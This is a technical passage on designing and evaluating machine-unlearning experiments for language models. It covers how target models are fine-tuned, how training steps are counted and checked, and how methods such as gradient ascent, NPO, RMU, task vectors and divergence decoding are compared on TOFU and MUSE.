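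Many unlearning methods train on retained text to limit the damage, and measuring the damage on that same text can understate it. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues give the methods a separate set of retain texts and use the original retain set only for evaluation. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues let methods train on the same retain set used for evaluation, because the methods they tested did poorly even with that advantage. They suggest that a later version could forbid it.

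Some facts will appear in both the forget set and the retain set however carefully the researchers divide the texts. In DUSK, the benchmark of invented professors, Jeung and colleagues knew which facts were shared because they had put them in both sets. With real texts, the experimenter can search the retain set for each answer and sort the questions into those answered only by the forget set, only by the retain set, or by both. The search will miss paraphrases, but correct answers from the retrained model point to some of the facts it missed.

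### When the forget set does not match what the model knows

In most benchmarks, the forget set contains exactly what the model learned about its subject. But people who ask a company to delete their data cannot see what the model has memorised, so their request may omit facts it knows and include others it never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, reproduced both errors with 20 of the TOFU authors. For each author, they fine-tuned the model on ten facts and requested the removal of only five. In a second version, the request also included five facts the model had never been trained on. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent. The table shows the average probability per token that the model gave to the correct answers.

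| Facts | Before unlearning | Request with 5 known facts per author | Request with 5 known and 5 unknown facts per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About authors to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only half of the facts about a person, unlearning damaged the other half hardly more than it damaged facts about unrelated authors. An experiment on knowledge removal should therefore leave some facts about each subject out of the forget set and test whether the method removes them too.

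Adding unknown facts to the request barely improved forgetting but did much more damage elsewhere. The similar level of forgetting in both versions makes the comparison fair in that respect. The damage looks smaller when measured by how much the model's written answers about the retained authors overlap with the correct ones. On this measure, Kim and colleagues found that the two versions ended at 0.640 and 0.609. The model had become far less certain of its answers but often still gave them.

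Kim and colleagues explain the damage through gradients. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_D the gradient on some other set of texts, one step of gradient ascent with learning rate λ changes the loss on the other texts by approximately

ΔL(D) ≈ λ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. For memorised facts, the overlap with the retained authors' gradient was small. For unknown facts it was much larger, because the update had no specific memory to remove and instead changed what the model uses for all its answers. The size of the gradients probably contributes too. The gradient is weak at first if the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.995, but strong from the first step if the answer is unfamiliar.

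Their remedy is to build the forget set from the model's own answers. The program repeatedly prompts the model for information about a person, splits the replies into single facts and keeps those that appear consistently. This suits knowledge removal better than untraining because it does not show which training document a fact came from. It also collects errors that the model makes consistently.

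Even after fine-tuning, the information in a model may not match the forget set. A small model may fail to learn part of the text, as OPT-1.3B apparently did with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and a contaminated base model may contain information beyond the forget set. Testing both the base model and the target model on every question before unlearning reveals both problems. Evaluators can then separately report questions that the base model already answered or that the target model never learned to answer.

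## Fine-tuning the content into the model

After choosing the texts and the base model, researchers train the target model. The training settings determine how firmly the model learns the forget set, and so how hard the later unlearning test will be.

### Published recipes

For both novels and news, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, in batches of 32 passages. Maini and colleagues also used five epochs and batches of 32, but each item in their batches is a single question with its answer. Their learning rate rose gradually to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch, which is called a warm-up. Neither paper gives a reason for five epochs.

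In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one program, and the TOFU and MUSE code pages now direct users to that program. They also trained new target models for TOFU because users had run into poor quality and tokenisation problems with the old ones. The new models are versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The smallest needs 20 GB of graphics memory and about 15 minutes per experiment. The paper does not state the learning rate for these models, but it does for 60 others they trained on versions of the TOFU data to test evaluation scores. The last row of the table gives that recipe.

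| Experiment | Base model | Epochs | Learning rate | Schedule | Optimiser | Steps for the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books | ICLM-7B | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | Constant | Probably AdamW | About 122 |
| MUSE News | Llama 2 7B | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | Constant | Probably AdamW | About 183 |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B, Phi-1.5 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | Linear warm-up in the first epoch | AdamW | 625 |
| OpenUnlearning test models | Llama 3.2 1B | 5 or 10 | 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ | Not stated | Paged AdamW | About 625 or 1,250 |

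The entry for MUSE is marked "probably" because Lee and colleagues name AdamW only for the unlearning run. Paged AdamW uses the same update rule as AdamW, but moves some of its stored numbers to ordinary memory when the GPU runs low on memory.

The recipes look more alike than they are, because the training loss covers different things. In MUSE the training texts are plain prose, so the model learns to predict whole passages. Maini and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer. For a question q with an answer a of |a| tokens, it is

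ℓ(w) = −(1/|a|) · Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁; w)

They then average over all the pairs, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. TOFU fine-tunes a model on the same questions it later uses for testing, while MUSE fine-tunes a model on the text of a novel and then tests it with questions in a form absent from the fine-tuning data. This probably explains much of the gap between Llama 2's 0.98 on TOFU and the MUSE target model's 59.4 out of 100 on questions about the Harry Potter books.

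### Converting epochs into steps

For texts with T tokens in total, trained for E epochs in batches of B passages of L tokens each, the number of steps is

steps = E · T / (B · L)

In MUSE, each training step processes B · L = 32 × 2,048 = 65,536 tokens. The Books forget set has 1.1 million tokens, so it takes about 17 steps per epoch, or 84 over five epochs. The target model also trains on 0.5 million tokens of wiki articles, which raises the five-epoch total to about 122 steps.

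Even this figure is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues mention that the target model had also seen the extra retain texts, which they set aside for the unlearning methods to train on. If those texts were part of the same training run, the target model for Books took about 137 steps, and the one for News took about 305 rather than 183. The paper does not make clear whether the retrained model also saw them. It should have seen them, because otherwise the two models differ by more than the forget set.

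Each training example in TOFU is one question-answer pair. With 4,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch takes 125 steps and five epochs take 625, which matches the checkpoint number of the released Phi-1.5 model.

Step counts are more useful than epochs for comparing experiments on different corpora, because the weights change once per step regardless of corpus size. If a researcher copied the TOFU recipe but fine-tuned on only two invented authors, or 40 pairs, each epoch would have one full batch and one partly filled batch. Five epochs would then be 5 or 10 updates, depending on whether the program skips the partly filled batch. The researcher could truthfully report "five epochs at 10⁻⁵, following TOFU", but the model would hardly have begun to learn.

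The learning rate matters as well. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so one step usually moves a weight by no more than about λ, whether the gradient is large or small. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far any weight can travel:

- For MUSE Books, 122 steps at 10⁻⁵ give 0.0012.
- For TOFU, the sum is 0.0056 if the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up, and 0.0031 if it fell steadily to zero.

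TOFU's ceiling is thus 2.5 to 5 times as high, for a dataset with less than a tenth as many tokens. This is one reason to expect a TOFU target model to have learned its material thoroughly. The ceiling ignores batch size, and weights move much less than it allows when updates go in opposite directions, so it can show large differences between recipes but not small ones.

Epochs still matter because they count how often the model is trained on each text. The retrained model should have the same number of epochs as the target model, even though this gives it fewer steps. For Books, five epochs on the wiki articles alone take about 38 steps. Training the retrained model for 122 steps instead would take it through the articles 16 times, compared with five for the target model. It would then fit the retained material better for a reason unrelated to the novels. A paper should report both epochs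 and steps, along with the batch size and passage length.

### Checking that the model learned the content

Fine-tuning can finish without errors and still fail to get the text into the model. Scoring the base, target and retrained models before any unlearning shows whether this happened. On the forget set, the target model should score much higher than the other two. If it barely beats the retrained model, training on the retain set alone is enough to reach nearly the same score. On the retain set, the target and retrained models should score about the same.

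Lee and colleagues publish scores for two of the three models. The table shows these scores on a scale of 100, with 95% intervals that the team calculated by repeatedly resampling the test items.

| | Books, target | Books, retrained | News, target | News, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing passages from the forget set | 99.8 (99.8–99.9) | 14.3 (13.6–15.1) | 58.4 (54.1–62.9) | 20.8 (18.5–23.7) |
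| Questions about the forget set | 59.4 (52.7–66.0) | 28.9 (22.1–35.7) | 63.9 (58.7–69.0) | 33.1 (26.8–39.5) |
| Questions about the retain set | 66.9 (59.6–73.8) | 74.5 (68.4–80.0) | 55.2 (50.7–59.9) | 55.0 (50.3–59.8) |

Both target models clearly learned from the forget set, but the same recipe produced almost perfect recitation of the novels and only partial recitation of the news articles, even though the News model took more steps. The number of epochs therefore does not predict how much a model will memorise. The experiments used different base models and different kinds of text, so the table cannot show which was responsible. ICLM-7B had probably not memorised the novels already, since the retrained model started from the same weights and scored only 14.3. But ICLM-7B may have already learned the characters and plot, which would make the text easier to memorise. The base model's score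 on the questions would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it.

A model can also learn the facts in a text without memorising much of its wording. The News model recited far less of its forget set than the Books model did, but answered questions about its own at least as well. An experimenter who checked only recitation would conclude that the model had learned the news articles poorly.

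Membership inference is a more sensitive check than recitation. Lee and colleagues used a test based on the least likely tokens in each passage. On News, the test separated the forget set from the hold-out set almost perfectly in the target model, but hardly better than chance in the retrained model. So practically every article had affected the News model, including those it could not recite.

On Books, the same test separated the forget set from the hold-out set much less well, even though the target model recites the forget set almost perfectly. The likely reason is that the hold-out set is also Harry Potter text. If a target model responds to hold-out text much as it does to its training text, researchers should check the hold-out set again before using it to measure unlearning.

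The target and retrained models have nearly equal retain scores on News, as they should. On Books, the target model scored 7.6 points lower than the retrained model, although both were trained on the wiki articles. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that learning the novels interfered with learning the wiki articles, in which case an unlearning method would start with a lower retain score that it did not cause.

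The prompts should have the same format in training and testing. In Dorna and colleagues' program, Llama 2 gets plain labels for the question and the answer, while Llama 3.2 gets its own chat format, with a general instruction and a fixed date. A model tested in the wrong format may answer badly and appear not to have learned the material.

The choice of score also matters, and Dorna and colleagues used 60 test models to show how much. Half of the models trained on all the facts in TOFU, and the other half trained without the true facts about 20 of the authors in the dataset. To make the test harder, the researchers varied the form of the training data. In the first half, some models learned about the 20 authors from the original answers, some from paraphrases and some from Wikipedia-style biographies. In the second half, some models trained on false answers about the same authors or on biographies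 of real celebrities. The researchers trained each version with five learning rates and two training lengths.

For each score, the researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen informed model would score higher than a randomly chosen uninformed one. Guessing would give 0.5. Word overlap with the right answer, which Maini and colleagues used to show that fine-tuning had worked, reached 0.79, and the probability of the right answer reached 0.82. The best score, at 0.95, compared the probability of a paraphrased right answer with that of a similar wrong one. Wrong answers in the right style can raise word overlap, and stronger training can raise the probability of anything phrased like the training data. Comparing two answers of the same form cancels much of both effects. The test covers only one small model and one dataset, but it is a good reason not to rely on word overlap alone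 when checking a target model.

### Too little and too much training

If the target model has learned only part of the forget set, the later test will count facts that the model never learned as removed by the unlearning method. Small models such as Phi-1.5 and OPT-1.3B are the most likely to have this problem.

Weak learning also makes the measurements less precise. The range for measuring removal is the gap between the target and retrained models, which for recitation is 85.5 points on Books and 37.6 on News. The News target model's score is uncertain by about 4.4 points in either direction, or 12% of the gap. On Books, the larger of the two uncertainties is less than 1% of the gap. A test on Books could therefore distinguish two unlearning methods that differ by a tenth of the gap, but a test on News might not.

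One problem with too much training is that the model overfits to a particular wording. Maini and colleagues expected the exact phrasing used in training to have an inflated probability, so one of their scores uses a paraphrase of the right answer instead. Dorna and colleagues also rephrase the questions, because TOFU otherwise tests models on the same questions they were trained on. Without such precautions, an unlearning method could appear to have removed a fact when it had only made the model less likely to produce the trained wording.

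Another problem is the weak gradient on text that the model already knows well. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. If the correct token has probability p, the rate at which the loss changes with that token's raw score is

∂(−log p)/∂z = p − 1

The gradient is −0.5 at p = 0.5 and −0.005 at p = 0.995, a hundred times weaker. Plain gradient ascent would therefore start very slowly on a heavily trained model and speed up as the model became less certain. AdamW offsets much of this difference by rescaling the updates, but the direction of the first few steps then depends on a very small gradient. Two target models that both answer every question correctly can thus respond differently to the same unlearning settings.

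Heavy training can also make the experiment less realistic. A model that recites 99.8% of a forget set is a suitable test case for a company whose model reproduces a famous novel, but a poor one for removing information about a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, the case Maini and colleagues had in mind, or for removing one of the many books that Cooper and colleagues found had left little trace in most models.

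There is no published threshold for how long to train. One way to choose is to save the model after every epoch and score each saved version on recitation, the original questions and rephrased questions. If the score on the original questions keeps rising after the score on the rephrased ones has levelled off, the model is mostly learning the wording in the extra epochs. The experimenter then uses the same number of epochs for the retrained model as for the chosen version.

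It also helps to apply the unlearning methods to both an earlier and a later version of the fine-tuned model. If the methods' ranking changes, the result depends on the fine-tuning as much as on the methods. Fine-tuning can vary widely in strength. Among Dorna and colleagues' test models, the heaviest training used five times the learning rate and twice the epochs of the lightest, so the learning rates summed over training were ten times as large. Yet they classify every model trained on the full set of facts as having learned them.

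### How the content was learned

Two target models can score equally well on the forget set and still differ in how easily it can be removed from them. In most benchmarks, the model learns each text in one wording. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning works better when the model learns from several paraphrases instead, although a fact learned in many forms might be expected to be harder to remove. A possible explanation is that a model trained on one sentence stores the fact together with its wording, so unlearning acts mostly on the wording. Several paraphrases share the fact but not the wording, so unlearning may then act more on the fact itself.

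The same paper found that it is hard to remove a single fact that the model learned as part of a longer text. This matters for benchmarks such as MUSE, where a passage of 2,048 tokens can contain dozens of facts. Removing the whole passage, as MUSE requires, may be easier than removing one sentence of it. In TOFU, each training example is a separate question and answer, so good results there do not show that a method can remove a single fact from running prose.

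The number of exposures seems to matter too. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that facts learned in pretraining were harder to remove when they occurred more often in the pretraining data. This is a correlation, and frequency alone may not be the cause, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. The fact that Montreal is in Canada, for example, is connected to many other things a model knows.

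Fine-tuning could test this directly, because the experimenter controls how often each fact occurs. Existing benchmarks already differ widely in this respect. TOFU trains a model on each question-answer pair five times. In RESTOR, Rezaei and colleagues planted false facts about real people. Each false fact appeared about 60 times in the data, so the model was trained on it roughly 300 times over five epochs. The same unlearning settings are therefore unlikely to suit both benchmarks.

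Adding paraphrases to a dataset usually also increases the number of times the model is trained on each fact, so the effects of paraphrasing and repetition are easy to confuse. If paraphrases make removal easier and repetition makes it harder, the two effects could partly cancel out. A fair comparison would keep the number of exposures to each fact constant, for example by training one model for five epochs on a single wording and another for one epoch on five wordings.

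Training for longer might even help with removal. In grokking, a model first fits its training data but begins to do well on new examples only after much more training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to models saved before and after this change. The methods needed fewer updates on the later versions and did less damage to what the models should keep. The paper links this to a smaller overlap between the gradients of the forget set and the retain set, which fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of the damage done by gradient ascent.

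However, most of these experiments used image classifiers, with one language test modelled on TOFU. The result may not apply well to injected facts, because grokking depends on a general rule to discover, and no rule connects an invented author's name with a birthplace. Training for ten epochs instead of five will make the model memorise the answers more firmly without producing grokking.

Fine-tuning also damages the model's existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on synthetic facts about invented individuals, then fine-tuned them on new individuals, which quickly corrupted their memories of the old ones. Because the damage occurs early, stopping a little sooner does not prevent it. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data may reduce it, but the retrained model would then need the same mixture.

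The target model may therefore be worse than the base model at ordinary questions before unlearning begins. The retrained model will also have become worse, but not necessarily by as much. On MUSE Books, its fine-tuning runs for less than a third as many steps as the target model's and includes no novels.

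## The unlearning methods under test

Most unlearning methods train the target model a little further, with a loss made of two parts:

L(w) = L_forget(w) + γ · L_retain(w)

Lowering L_forget makes the model unlearn the forget set, lowering L_retain preserves its performance on the retain set, and γ sets how much L_retain counts. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU differ mainly in L_forget. Other methods do arithmetic on the model's weights or output scores.

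### Gradient ascent, alone and with a retain term

Let p(x; w) be the probability that a model with weights w gives to a text x, or to an answer given its question. Gradient ascent uses

L_forget(w) = average over the forget set of log p(x; w)

Gradient ascent needs only the target model and the forget set. But log p has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling long after the content is gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". When they removed 5% of the TOFU authors, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero. Its answers about the removed authors briefly moved closer to the retrained model's, then moved away again. The model often ends up repeating itself, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

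The usual remedy is a retain term, of which there are two common kinds. One is ordinary training on the retain set, where L_retain is the average of −log p(x; w) over those texts. The combination with gradient ascent is often called gradient difference, or GradDiff. The other kind is a KL penalty, which compares the model's predictions with those of the target model. If w₀ stands for the target model's weights and v runs over all possible next tokens, the penalty at each position in a retained text is

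KL = Σᵥ p(v; w) · log [ p(v; w) / p(v; w₀) ]

The KL penalty is zero when the model undergoing unlearning and the target model make the same predictions. Ordinary training rewards only the token that actually came next, while the KL penalty preserves the target model's whole set of predictions, including its errors and anything it learned from the forget set that shows up on retained text.

Neither term fully solves the problem, because the gradient from the forget set tends to dominate the updates. In MUSE, gradient ascent with either term erased much of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and the KL version also left more of the news articles in the model than retraining did. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared retain terms used with NPO and recommends the KL penalty as the default because it protected other knowledge more strongly.

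### Negative preference optimisation

NPO replaces the loss of gradient ascent with one that has a lower limit. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer and has no preferred one:

L_forget(w) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log [ 1 + ( p(x; w) / p(x; w₀) )^β ]

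The fraction compares the text's present probability with its probability in the target model. As the fraction approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is little left to gain from further unlearning. The gradient for each text is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

m = 2 · p(x; w)^β / ( p(x; w)^β + p(x; w₀)^β )

This multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely, at a rate controlled by the setting β. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

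Suppose a text is a single token, and unlearning has lowered its probability from 0.9 in the target model to 0.01. The gradient of log p is (1/p)·∇p, so gradient ascent weights ∇p by 1/p, and NPO weights it by m/p. Wang and colleagues blame the factor 1/p for the collapse, since it puts the most weight on tokens that unlearning has already made unlikely. At p = 0.01 this factor is 100, but the updates are not 100 times as large, because an unlikely token's probability also responds less to a change in its raw score. The last two columns therefore show the size of the gradient with respect to the raw score, which is 1 − p for gradient ascent and m(1 − p) for NPO.

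| Method | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.9 | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.01 | Push on raw score at p = 0.9 | Push on raw score at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 1.1 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1.1 | 78 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Under gradient ascent, the push grows tenfold and then stays close to 1 however unlikely the token becomes, so the model keeps changing just as fast even when there is nothing left to remove. Under NPO with β = 1, the push falls to about a fifth of its initial value.

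With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues used in MUSE, NPO hardly slows down on a single token. The slowing depends on the length of the text, because p(x; w) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If the probability of each token in a 20-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, m falls to 0.2. A program that averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens would get 0.95, so its version of NPO would be close to gradient ascent. AdamW's rescaling also undoes part of the slowing when the probabilities of all the texts fall together. A retain term helps because its gradient comes to dominate as the forget gradient shrinks.

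Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with ordinary training on the retained data and got reasonable results on TOFU even when they removed half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO can still collapse without a retain term, as it did within one epoch in MUSE.

NPO more typically fails by removing the wording and leaving the fact. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the target model had learned that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." The paper's explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so the probability the trained sentence loses goes to other continuations, and the most likely of these are often paraphrases. Its remedy is to penalise the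 model's most confident answers along with the original text.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) comes from the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues. It works on the inside of the model instead of its predictions. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers that one layer hands to the next are its activations. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that its activations on the forget set move towards a fixed random direction:

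L_forget(w) = average over the forget set of ‖h(x; w) − c·u‖²

Here h(x; w) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, u is a random vector drawn once at the start, c sets its length, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. The retain term is the squared distance between h(x; w) and h(x; w₀) on retained texts, which keeps those activations close to the target model's. As a result, the later layers receive noise for text that concerns the forget set and normal input for other text.

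RMU is efficient because it updates only a small part of the network. It is still a standard comparison; for example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested its new method against RMU and NPO. The main difficulty is choosing the layer and c. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues found that a middle layer worked better than an early or late one, and that a badly chosen c could work against removal. They chose layer 9 and c = 4 for Phi-1.5, and layer 21 and c = 2 for Llama 2 7B. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs all activation features, including some that the forget set shares with the retained knowledge.

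### Task vectors

The task-vector method trains the target model further on the forget set until it overfits, which gives a reinforced model. The difference between the two sets of weights should point in the direction of "knowing these texts better", so the method takes a step the opposite way:

w_unlearned = w₀ − α · (w_reinforced − w₀)

The number α sets the step length. The loss does not diverge, because all the training is ordinary training. The method's weakness is the direction of the step. The target model already knows the texts, so training it on them again may show little about how it first learned them.

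In MUSE, the method left the target model almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues list α as 512 for both corpora, although the formula in their paper has no α. A step 512 times as long as the original weight change would normally ruin a model, so either the further training barely moved the weights or the implementation differs from the description. The method did have an effect when Rezaei and colleagues ran it on Books with OLMo 2 7B. The model's score for reciting the forget set fell from 0.49 to 0.13, just below the retrained model's 0.17, but its score on questions about the retain set also fell, from 0.62 to 0.48.

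### Who's Harry Potter, in two versions

Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent because most tokens in a novel have little to do with its content. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising "Harry" mostly impairs the model's handling of "my name is". And if the model predicts "Ron" for the name of Harry's best friend, penalising "Ron" just makes it output "Hermione". Their four-step technique instead aims to replace each token with the word that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

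1. They fine-tune the model further on the books, together with synthetic discussions and encyclopedia entries about them. This reinforced model expects Harry Potter everywhere. It continues "The scar on his" with "forehead".
2. GPT-4 lists about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggests a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts".
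3. For each passage, the original model reads the version with the substitutes and the reinforced model reads the real one. If s and r are the raw scores that the two models give to a candidate token, its generic score is s − α · max(r − s, 0), with α = 5. The token with the highest generic score becomes the new label for that position.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the real text with these labels as the correct answers, for about 150 steps.

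Suppose "Ron" has a raw score of 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced one, while "her" has 7 in both. The generic score of "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 and that of "her" stays at 7, so "her" becomes the label. The model learns to continue a passage full of Harry Potter names as if it were an ordinary story.

Eldan and Russinovich also tried the technique on Phi-1.5 after adding the books to its training data, an early use of the fine-tune-first design. The results were similar to those for Llama 2, and they reported only the Llama 2 results. The technique depends on distinctive names, and they expected non-fiction to be harder to unlearn. Some knowledge survived; for example, the model still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

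The method called "WHP" in MUSE is much simpler. It also trains a reinforced model, but then combines the two models' probabilities for each next token while they are generating text:

p_unlearned(v) = p_target(v) − α · (p_reinforced(v) − p_target(v))

The method uses no generic substitutes, new labels or final fine-tuning. It leaves the target model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them still has the content. The formula can also produce negative numbers. With α = 256, the value Lee and colleagues chose for Books, this happens to any token whose probability rises by more than 0.4% of its former value, so the method works much like a ban on those tokens.

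A poor score for WHP in MUSE is therefore weak evidence against the original technique. Eldan and Russinovich themselves tested a version without the generic substitutes, and it failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

### What the methods require

The table shows what each method needs besides the target model and the forget set. The times are for one step on the eight processors that Lee and colleagues used. For task vectors and WHP, the times are for training the reinforced model.

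| Method | Retain texts | Copy of the target model | Separate training run | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | No | 4.14 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | Yes | No | No | 6.05 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No | 7.58 |
| NPO | No | Yes | No | 5.68 |
| NPO, retain training | Yes | Yes | No | 7.59 |
| NPO, KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No | 9.11 |
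| RMU | Yes | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Task vectors | No | Yes | Yes | 4.14 |
| WHP, original | No | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| WHP, MUSE version | No | Yes, also in use | Yes | 4.14 |

NPO needs only one number per text from its copy of the target model, and a program can compute that number in advance, whereas the KL penalty needs a probability for every possible token at every position.

### Starting from an earlier version of the model

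The method that Rezaei and colleagues propose in *Revisiting the Past*, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), computes the task vector from an earlier saved version instead of the target model. Let w_early be the weights of the saved version, w_f its weights after training on the forget set, and w_r its weights after further training on a sample of the retain set. Then

w_unlearned = w₀ − α · (w_f − w_early) + β · (w_r − w_early)

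where α and β set the two step lengths (this β has nothing to do with NPO's). In the fine-tune-first design, the base model can serve as the saved version.

The table gives results for removing 10% of the TOFU authors from OLMo 2 7B. For each answer, GPT-4o picked the closest match among the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several wrong ones. The last column counts a match with either of the first two as correct.

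| Model | True answer gone | Matches the retrained model's answer | Correct on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Retrained model | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MSA, from the base model | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Task vectors | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 45% | 23% | 83% |

RMU removed the most and did the least damage, but the resulting model often refused to answer, so it rarely matched the retrained model. On Books, MSA came close to the retrained model in reciting the forget set (0.16 against 0.17) and in answering questions about the retain set (0.65 against 0.67). Which of RMU and MSA did better depends on whether the goal is knowledge removal or untraining.

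A company would need a version of the model saved before it was first trained on the text, but not too long before. OLMo's base model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The retain score on Books was still 0.63 with a version saved at 3.7 trillion tokens, but fell to 0.45 with one saved at 2.2 trillion.

### Steering with two small models

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, leave the target model alone and train two much smaller models. On TOFU, one of them learns all the authors and the other only those to be kept. Their disagreement shows what the forget set contributes. At each token, the method adds it to the target model's raw scores:

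s(v) = s_target(v) + α · [ s_without(v) − s_with(v) ]

A token's score stays the same if the small models rate it equally likely, and drops if only the one trained on the forget set rates it likely. This resembles the WHP formula in MUSE, but it compares a model trained on the forget set with one that was not, whereas WHP compares two models trained on it, one more than the other. Using raw scores also avoids negative probabilities. A variant bans the k tokens on which the small models differ most.

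Merchant and Levy used models with 1 billion weights to steer Llama 3.1 8B. This adds about 25% to the computation. They scored each method on a combination of forgetting, privacy and utility. The retrained model and divergence decoding with α = 1.5 both scored 0.78. NPO and RMU each scored 0.67, and gradient ascent scored 0.63. The variant with banned tokens scored 0.85, but only because it forgot more than the retrained model (0.80 against 0.53 for forgetting).

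The method did less well on MUSE News, where it only slightly outperformed the best earlier methods on questions and trailed some of them on recitation. It works best when the small models belong to the same family as the large one. With small models from OLMo, Gemma or Qwen, the TOFU score fell to between 0.44 and 0.59, below that of plain gradient ascent.

As with WHP in MUSE, the content remains in the target model's weights. To change the weights, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned the target model to imitate the steered predictions on the forget set. The resulting model scored 0.73 and ran without the two small models.

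## Setting the learning rate, steps, optimiser and stopping point

The scores in the previous section depend on the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps and the stopping point. Changing these settings can reverse the ranking of two methods.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* shows that the learning rate can change which unlearning method scores higher. It compares RMU with KL minimisation (gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set) on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model learned the test material in pretraining, so there is no retrained model to compare against. The score is the average result on retained concepts minus the average result on forgotten ones, measured on images and questions that the methods did not train on. When both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU scored clearly higher and KL minimisation seemed to have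 no effect. At 5×10⁻⁵, KL minimisation scored much higher. A benchmark that fixed either rate for every method would have shown a clear winner and missed the reversal, and five of the eight earlier benchmarks that the paper reviews use one setting for all methods.

The paper then tuned each method separately. It tried four learning rates for each, trained for eight epochs with one random seed, and kept the version that scored best on the training examples. The table shows the test scores, averaged here from the paper's results on six kinds of question, with the selected learning rate in brackets.

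| Model | Before unlearning | KL minimisation | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.8 | 34.0 (5×10⁻⁵) | 17.9 (5×10⁻⁵) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.5 | 0.6 (2×10⁻⁵) | 31.3 (5×10⁻⁵) |

The order reverses again between the two models, even after tuning. But the search for KL minimisation on Qwen stopped at 2×10⁻⁵, where the method had hardly any effect, so it did not include the higher rate that worked on LLaVA. On each model, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at one end of the range tried, usually the top, so a better value may lie outside it.

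Testing a narrow range of learning rates can also make a working method look ineffective. One method in the comparison trains the model to reply that it does not know. On questions about fruit, three of its four learning rates left Qwen's accuracy on the forget set unchanged after eight epochs. Only the highest rate worked, at 2×10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the rate that most language-model experiments use.

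### The stopping rule in MUSE

For MUSE, Lee and colleagues ran all versions of gradient ascent and NPO with AdamW, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32. After each epoch they measured utility, the score on questions about the retain set, and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's. If it never did, they used the model from the tenth epoch. One epoch over the forget set takes about 17 updates on Books and 12 on News.

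| | Books: epoch | Books: utility | News: epoch | News: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | – | 66.9 | – | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | – | 74.5 | – | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 1 | 10.7 | 7 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 5 | 37.2 | 10 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1 | 22.8 | 10 | 40.5 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 4 | 44.6 | 10 | 45.4 |

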